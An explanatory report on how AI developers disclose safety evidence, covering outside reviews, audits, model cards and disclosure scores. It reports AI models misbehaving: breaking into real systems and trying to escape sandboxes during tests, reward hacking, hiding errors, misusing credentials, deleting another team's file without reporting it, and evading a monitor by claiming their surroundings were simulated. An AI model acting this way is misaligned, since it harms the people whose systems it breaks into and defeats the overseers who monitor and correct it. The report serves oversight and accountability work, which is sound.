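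The survey's design was a bigger problem than the miscounted answer. Anthropic defined the lowest option, "unlikely", as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. METR also criticised the survey's title and wording, which might have encouraged employees to understate what the model could do. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

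METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, because METR's own tests and months of public use had provided further evidence. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. A developer could accurately write that METR agreed with its conclusion, yet give readers the wrong impression of the argument METR had reviewed. Evidence from months of public use is also unavailable before a release.

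### Mythos 5.1 and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access for testing. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left AISI out. Similar US organisations did receive access.

Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. These statements explain who could use the model, but a developer can let a government body test a model before offering it to that country's customers.

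The decision prompted fears that American developers were becoming protectionist. The US government had already restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over the summer, before restoring access. The British government's public response was mild, with the Cabinet Office saying that AISI continued to collaborate closely with companies, including Anthropic. AISI still had access to some American models, having tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week Mythos 5.1 came out.

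A fuller explanation emerged later that month, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy may explain the treatment of Mythos 5.1, though the report does not establish this. AISI's test of Astra fits the policy only if US authorities had tested that model first.

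The US government expanded its own testing. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models for a voluntary review. It allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

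The White House decided not to publish the framework it uses to evaluate models. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Without the framework, readers cannot judge what passing a US government test means, though there may be security reasons for keeping some tests secret.

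AISI has published some of its work in detail, including an investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues of a security incident in its own tests. The public therefore probably lost more information than Anthropic did when Anthropic left AISI out. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so an independent test of Mythos 5.1 could also have shown what British users of Fable 5.1 might obtain if the safeguards failed. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so the exclusion was not permanent.

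### From voluntary reviews to audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit provides. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

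The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. On this scale, METR's reviews are probably close to AAL-1. METR saw valuable private material, but Anthropic chose much of it, and METR could verify only some of it.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable verdict. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Audit findings would expire when their main assumptions stopped being true, and a separate body would supervise the auditors. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from such a system but would also face stricter rules.

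The EU's Code of Practice has developers attach any available outside reports to their Model Reports, and the EU is working on a way to judge which outside evaluators are qualified. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject and how to test for it, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

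The experts generally welcomed the proposal but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and managerial independence. These criteria may be hard to apply because the developer usually controls access to the model. Even an evaluator that accepts no money may hesitate to publish harsh findings if it wants to test the next model. The AI Office says its current views may change as the field develops.

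In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, following an accord they signed with the White House in September. The auditors will "monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027.

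Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies have until the end of January to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after they are due to hire the auditors, so an auditor may start work before the company has decided what it should be audited against.

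The listed commitments don't require companies to publish the auditors' findings, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm for a narrow, confidential job. The commitment would be much more useful if the company asked the auditor to check whether it follows its own safety framework, and published the auditor's conclusion and the terms of the work.

Companies can also arrange outside reviews without a new accord. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. It had not done so when the report came out, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The commentary urges the Trust to request one at least next time.

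### Independence, access and security

Developers have good commercial and security reasons to limit access. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR examined all five redactions and found that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some information from one passage could have been published with little harm. Readers who can't see the redacted text at least know that an outsider has read it and found that it does not undermine the argument.

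Outside testing can also create dangers, as the Mythos 5 incident at AISI showed. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic reports that internet access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer is. Testers who run a model without safeguards need secure systems. But Anthropic's own tests also led to break-ins, so the incident is an argument for better security wherever models are tested rather than for excluding outsiders.

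Outsiders who get access to confidential information usually face restrictions on what they may publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of both of the 2026 METR reviews discussed here. A veto can mislead readers even if the developer never edits a review, because the developer could block every unfavourable review and leave only honest, favourable ones for readers to see.

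Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR disclose that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review was never published. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redacting sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to protect secrets, such as showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. These protections could let a developer keep its secrets without being able to suppress an auditor's conclusions.

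## Which models get a report, when, and how it is kept current

Tests, safety cases and outside reviews help the public only if a report exists when people start using a model and still describes that model months later. This depends on what the developer counts as a new model, a release, and a reason to update a report.

Besides training models from scratch, developers now train existing models further, make smaller or specialised versions, add tools, or put different filters around the same weights. OpenAI noted in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A company that writes a report only after a big training run could therefore make a model considerably more capable without writing a new report.

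Release is also gradual. A model may go first to staff, then to selected testers, then to the public as a preview, before going on sale as a finished product. If the developer waits until the last step to publish a report, many people may use the model before then.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, while the model was still a preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in the version updated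 on 9 May, said that a detailed technical report would follow only once the 2.5 series was generally available.

The danger of a model depends on who can use it, whatever the company calls the release. Google had a reasonable point that a preview may change before the final version, so early test results may not describe the finished model. But it could have published a preliminary card on the first day, stating which version it had tested, and replaced it later.

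OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. If OpenAI had already tested whether a stronger model could help someone build weapons, the results set a rough upper limit on how much GPT-4.1 could help. But they were little guide to how readily GPT-4.1 refused harmful requests or how it behaved as an agent, since a weaker model can be worse at both.

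xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as one of the best models in the world, so it could hardly have used OpenAI's argument. After researchers at rival companies criticised the lack of a report, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after launch. Until then, outsiders knew that xAI had run tests but not what it had found.

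### Google's and OpenAI's reports in 2026

Google's main models now have cards, but the cards differ greatly in how much new safety evidence they contain. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report on severe risks. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper kind of model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) covers those risks in three short paragraphs, so it is not comparable to the Gemini 3 Pro report. That summer, Google had not yet released a Gemini 3.5 Pro to report on, according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*.

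The card for 3.5 Flash relies on tests of an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google says was its most generally capable model at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any of Google's critical levels, and Google judged that 3.5 Flash was not materially more capable in ways relevant to severe risk. Google therefore concluded that 3.5 Flash was also unlikely to reach a critical level.

The benchmarks on the card's web version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), make this argument less comfortable. They include 13 scores for both models, and 3.5 Flash did better on ten of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead on two tests of reasoning and one of long documents, while 3.5 Flash was ahead on every test of coding and agents. On a test of professional work that uses Elo ratings, as chess does, 3.5 Flash scored 1656 and 3.1 Pro scored 1314. By the standard formula, a lead of 342 points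 means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−342/400)) ≈ 0.88

so graders would be expected to prefer the newer model's work about 88% of the time. None of these tests measures the ability to make a weapon, and Google may be right that the improvement does not matter for severe risk. But readers need the evidence for that judgement, because the older model is clearly not the stronger of the two at everything.

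Google ran additional tests in cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold. It found that 3.5 Flash was still below the critical level. The card doesn't name the tests or give any scores, so readers can't tell how far below that level the model was.

Google used the same approach for smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* relies on the Gemini 3.1 Pro tests, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* initially did the same for a speech translation model. The argument is much stronger for the translation model, which Google found to be less capable than 3.1 Pro. On 26 August, Google DeepMind (2026) published a version of the audio card that also covered transcription. By then Google had also tested Gemini 3.7 Flash directly, and it cited both sets of results. It checked them against its new tracked levels as well as the critical ones.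 Google went back to publishing a separate safety report for Gemini 4 Argon.

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI published full system cards for GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.2 models, and a shorter addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6. Its decision about GPT-4.1 is therefore a poor guide to how it has recently handled its most capable models.

### Reports written as changes to an earlier one

Developers save work by describing only what is new. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with a document titled *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. The introduction describes the safety measures as "largely the same" as those in the GPT-5 system card from August and the GPT-5.1 addendum from November.

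With this format, nobody has to read the same description of a filter three times, and staff can spend their time on new tests. Regular readers also welcome short accounts of changes. In the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a regular reviewer of Anthropic's cards says they now come out so often that the review covers mainly what has changed.

A new reader who wants to understand the protections on GPT-5.2 has to start with the GPT-5 card, apply the changes for GPT-5.1, and then look for anything different in GPT-5.2. The word "largely" means that some safeguards may have changed, so the reader cannot assume that an old description still applies. Old test results are even harder to apply to a new model, because a filter that withstood attacks on GPT-5 may work less well with a stronger model behind it.

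The Gemini 3.5 Flash card refers readers to other documents even more often. It refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card for nine topics, including architecture, training data, known limitations and safety policies, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for risks and how Google reduces them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* in turn relies on the separate Gemini 3 Pro report for its severe-risk assessment, so the full account is spread across four documents.

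Google also reserves the right to update its cards. If it revised the Gemini 3 Flash card to reflect a change in that model, the 3.5 Flash card would link to text that Google had not written with 3.5 Flash in mind. Linking to a dated version would prevent this.

Results reported only as changes can also be hard to interpret. Google gives the 3.5 Flash scores for content safety only as differences from Gemini 3 Flash, such as −3.9% for text. A drop of four percentage points in a model's rate of unsafe answers could mean a fall from 5% to 1% or from 40% to 36%. Readers can't work out the absolute scores from older cards either, because Google has since changed the tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable.

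An update would be much easier to use if it began by listing the parts of earlier reports that still apply, the dated document that contains each one, and the tests the developer repeated on the new model. OpenAI could then keep the short format, and readers could see which evidence came from GPT-5.2 itself.

### Use inside the company before release

A company publishes a system card when it releases a model, but its staff may already have used the model for weeks, often as an agent with access to the company's own systems. The model can do harm in this period even if the company never releases it.

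On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and evaluation. All six incidents involved unreleased models, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. A system card tied to a product launch therefore could not have warned anyone at the time.

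OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties in California and the EU. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally. The clause on internal use concerns the risk that a model gets around human oversight. That is probably the most urgent danger from an agent inside a company, but the clause doesn't mention others, such as how fast an internal model could advance AI research.

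On 18 November, OpenAI described two reviews, one before staff use a model and one before its release. Both come earlier than a system card. During the research stage, before either review, monitoring automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

These reviews require someone at the company to decide at a fixed point whether the evidence is good enough, but the public doesn't get a report then. OpenAI could partly address this by including both reviews in the eventual system card, with their dates, the model version each covered, and any incident in between. Readers could then see how long staff had used the model and whether it had behaved as the first review predicted. Models that OpenAI never releases would still need a separate account.

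Anthropic covers some internal use in its Risk Reports. The August 2026 edition describes how the company monitors its internal coding agents and the further protections it applies to the most autonomous ones. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that this work had left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its most serious known incidents occurred in this gap in monitoring.

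The same post describes training problems that can arise before a model has a card. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking. It had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system that managed them, and it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. It had also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought.

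Regulators may learn of an incident through a separate channel. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company informed the EU's AI Office as well as the public. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

### Corrections after Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. On 30 July it disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The table compares Anthropic's initial statements with what it published later.

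| Subject | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's behaviour | June: low level of misalignment, similar to Opus 4.8 | September: more severe behaviour than earlier system cards had reported |
| Cause of the incidents | July: mainly an operational failure | September: also biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Number of incidents | July: three | September: four |
| An internal research model that stopped its attack | July: possible sign that newer models respond better | September: possibly luck |
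| Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment | July: very low | August: low |

A fuller investigation can reverse a reassuring result, as it did for the internal model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) noted that the company's newest model had recognised a real target and stopped on its own, but cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. No system card would have needed correcting, since Anthropic did not intend to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

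New tests only partly support the June comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that tempted them to push past the limits of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 35%. On a test of biased reasoning, with 12 scenarios run five times each, Mythos 5 did slightly better, averaging about 4 against about 4.6 for Opus 4.8 on a scale where 1 is best. The June comparison reduced a broad audit to a single claim, which hid a large difference in how often the models try to escape a sandbox, the behaviour that turned out to matter.

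In September Anthropic also explained how it had chosen which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two versions, only one of which had practised on exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. This trade-off is more useful for judging the release than the final audit score, because it shows what the company gave up and how little warning its tests provided.

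The investigation also cast doubt on a safeguard in the Risk Report of 14 August. Anthropic ran part of the monitoring system described there on the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents first disclosed, so the finding is more worrying for internal use than for the public product. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published less than two weeks later, relied on the August Risk Report for its "low" rating, so readers of that card needed this result too.

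The timing of the Opus 5 card is more awkward, because new evidence had undercut part of its argument by the day it came out. Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July and found all three incidents on 24 July, the same day it published its "very low" rating for Opus 5. That rating rested partly on the rating for Mythos 5's twin, Fable 5. Staff had presumably finished the card before anyone understood what the search had found, and Anthropic published the incidents six days after the card.

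Evidence can also go unnoticed for months. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and took place in January 2026. Anthropic released the model in February but did not discover the incident until August. A developer that searched its test records before every launch might catch such a case in time to include it in the model card.

On 11 June, two days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected mislabelled graphs and a wrong test setting. It also rewrote the description of a safeguard it had just changed and removed a footnote that no longer applied, according to the changelog. Anthropic dates corrections to its incident posts as well. On 10 September, it noted that a malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes.

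The larger change of judgement, from very low to low risk, appeared in new documents, including Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Someone working from a June copy of the Mythos 5 card will not see it, so that card needs a dated note linking to the later findings.

Google says only that it may update its model cards, while the EU's Code of Practice sets conditions and a six-month limit for updates to its confidential reports. Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models outside system cards, with criteria for what to report and when. A sensible criterion would be to review every card that depends on a risk rating whenever that rating changes. Under that rule, the Opus 5 card would have been due for review on 14 August, three weeks after it came out.

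## What outsiders can and cannot learn from the reports

Even an up-to-date report can leave outsiders unsure how much of it to believe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with a coding model on 5 February, contains commitments, results that others could reproduce, and judgements that readers can criticise but not check, and it also omits some information.

OpenAI states that it is treating the model as High in cybersecurity, its first model with that rating, and has activated the corresponding safeguards. Readers can use this statement without testing the model because it is a commitment about OpenAI's conduct, not the model's ability. If the safeguards were not running, the statement would be false, and California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. OpenAI applied the rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold,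 though it had no definitive evidence that it had.

Outsiders could largely reproduce the score on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of security flaws in web applications, because OpenAI names the version and explains how it ran the test. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each, without showing the model the source code or describing the flaw. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, 87%. Even without repeating the test, readers can work out that each model made 102 attempts, so the gap of three percentage points is about three attempts, which could easily be luck. Yet OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test consistency, and it had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for a High rating. If that judgement depended on the score, about three attempts separated a model below the High threshold from one above it.

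OpenAI also judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for this, so it relied on proxies such as the TerminalBench benchmark. Readers can argue that the proxies are poor, but they cannot reproduce OpenAI's reasoning from the scores to its conclusion.

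The clearest omission is from the internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI published only as a summary, without details that might help attackers. Readers know that this material is missing, but unmarked omissions are harder to notice. According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, without an audit for cheating. When Kouremetis tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Without those passes, the average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%. This does not show that Opus 4.6 cheated in Anthropic's test, but readers of the card would have had little reason to ask whether it did.

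### Scoring how much developers disclose

Several projects try to measure disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on society. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the index's researchers compiled the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

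The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and OpenAI's fell 14. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used in training in 2024 but not in 2025.

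The index covers much more than safety reports, but its findings on evaluations apply to them. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations of abilities and risks, usually without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot judge how much the overlap raised the scores.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses language models to score how fully AI models are documented. Its software searches the web for documents about a model, and three language models then label the information on each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, with the majority deciding. Safety evaluations count for 25% of the score, critical risks such as weapons for 20%, and risk mitigations for only 4%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

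xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gap was in information about deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 points between them. The topic is worth four points per model, so they lost 74% of the 200 points available.

*AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' overall safety practices, including disclosure. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they saw fit. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

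The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Some indicators measure agreement with the institute's aims as well as openness. For example, one of the ten indicators under "Information Sharing" is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025.

| | Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025) | AI Transparency Atlas (2025) | AI Safety Index (Summer 2026) |
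|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Openness about how companies build models and how people use them | Completeness of public documents | Safety practices, including disclosure |
| Who decides | A research team | Three language models, by majority | Seven experts |
| Anthropic | In a group averaging 36 out of 100 | About 80% | C+ |
| xAI | 14 out of 100 | About 80% | F |

xAI's results show how much a score depends on the method. The first two projects looked at different Grok models, but they also wanted different things. The Transparency Index has 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. The Atlas gives training data 15% of the marks and rewards any detailed text about safety that its software finds.

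### Why a high score does not show that a model is safe

A disclosure score gives a developer credit for publishing a result, whether the result is good or bad. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the model that screens conversations for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and found six universal jailbreaks. UK AISI developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, but it would have received the same credit for reporting that nobody had found any. A small company with a weak, harmless model would score badly if its card were only one page long.

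Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and worked with the index's researchers to update their disclosures scored considerably higher. A company could therefore raise its score substantially by assigning staff to reporting, without changing its safeguards.

The *AI Safety Index* grades show that a company can score much better on openness than on other parts of safety. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for "existential safety", which covers a company's plans and research for keeping much more powerful AI under control. In the same categories, OpenAI received a B− and a D+, and Google DeepMind a B− and a D.

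*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes rating how well a document supports a claim separately from how much confidence the evidence deserves. A reader scores the document from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as the threat model, the threshold and the route for corrections. Safeguards and residual risk have the most weight, at 18 points out of 100. The reader then labels confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. A developer that explained its reasoning clearly but withheld most of the evidence could score 85 with low confidence.

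Using Samadi's method would have given readers a useful warning about OpenAI's judgement on autonomy, which is clearly explained but rests on proxies. But the method cannot reveal a problem that the developer has missed. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, was long and detailed, yet the company found more severe misbehaviour only after release.

### Why reports are hard to compare

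Someone choosing between models, or deciding which company to regulate more closely, needs to compare reports. Campsie, Hall and wisdom tried to do this in September in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (2026). They collected 22 model and system cards with supporting pages, totaling about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The reports are hard to compare, which is a bigger problem than their length. Some developers write mainly about benchmarks, and others about safety or the decision to release. Some report dozens of measurements and others only a handful. Even when two developers use the same benchmark, they may use different tools, subsets of tasks or amounts of reasoning. Many older benchmarks are saturated, but replacing one prevents a direct comparison with earlier models. The properties that matter most, such as whether a model behaves differently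 when it suspects it is being tested, are among the hardest to measure.

Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the cards they studied, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Common headings would help readers find information, but they would not make the results comparable.

Jailbreak test results are hard to compare across companies. OpenAI's testers found a universal jailbreak about once every 229 hours, while the testers of Anthropic's early filters found none in more than 3,000 hours. These figures don't show that Anthropic's filters were at least ten times stronger, because the tests differed. OpenAI's testers attacked a single layer of its cybersecurity safeguards and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on all six sample requests. Anthropic was testing filters for a different kind of danger, and harmful cybersecurity requests can be especially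 hard to distinguish from legitimate work. OpenAI also noticed that skilled groups found jailbreaks faster than less skilled ones, so the number of hours means little without information about the testers.

Campsie and colleagues responded by condensing the reports into Pokémon-style trading cards. The website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, now has 28. The cards make it easier to see what each developer reports, but they have little room for caveats. For example, the card for GPT-6 Astra shows a score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, but the same model scored 63% with a different harness.

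Campsie and colleagues also note that Grok 4.6, from August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. This is hard to reconcile with the score of about 80% that Mamirov and colleagues had given xAI eight months earlier. The language models may have used too low a threshold for what counts as detailed.

### A common test of cheating

Outsiders can also compare models by giving them all the same test instead of relying on the developers' figures. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public website with results from 17 of its own benchmarks. One measures reward hacking on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

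*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent then finished without filing a report. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
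| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Nobody could have assembled this table from the developers' own reports, because each company tests for cheating in its own way. The differences are too large to be explained by small details of the method. Google DeepMind's three models have very different figures, so knowing who developed a model is a poor guide to how it behaves.

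Small differences deserve less weight. An average of about 4% could come from a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter a great deal to a business whose work resembles that scenario. A low score may also partly reflect the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and OpenAI found more signs of such suspicion in GPT-6.2 Astra than in earlier models.

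Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers do not train on them. This helps keep results comparable over time, but outsiders cannot repeat the test or look for faulty scenarios. Readers have to trust Gray Swan instead of the developer. That is still an improvement, because Gray Swan applies the same method to competing companies and has less reason to favour any one model.

The test also covers only part of what a safety report has to establish. A low rate of cheating does not show that a model cannot help with a weapon, or that its developer followed its own framework. Cheating on ordinary tasks still matters, partly because it may be a sign of worse behaviour. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

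### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders have to read a developer's framework and system card side by side to check whether the developer followed the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this for GPT-5.3-Codex and concluded that OpenAI might have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* on 10 February, five days after OpenAI published the card.

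The dispute concerns one row of a table in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. The row covers High capability in cybersecurity, and its column of required safeguards includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The column contains no other condition, so the Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require them.

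OpenAI pointed to a condition about autonomy in the neighbouring column on risks. One risk listed there is that the model could help people carry out more cyberattacks. The other is that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", it could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as sandboxes and monitoring. In OpenAI's view, safeguards against misalignment are necessary only when a model has both cyber and long-range autonomy capabilities.

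A separate table gives this view some support. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy also reaches High in any tracked area. For cybersecurity, that rule would add little if every model rated High in that area already needed the safeguards. Even so, the Midas Project's reading is more natural, because readers would expect a condition to appear in the column that sets the requirement. An earlier outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that High capability in cybersecurity "probably" triggers safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

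OpenAI addressed the question in a note in the system card, saying it had recently realised that the wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that any High model used internally needed these safeguards. It promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions. In the same section, OpenAI explained that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. OpenAI therefore came close to conceding that it lacked the full safeguards, but this left open whether it needed them.

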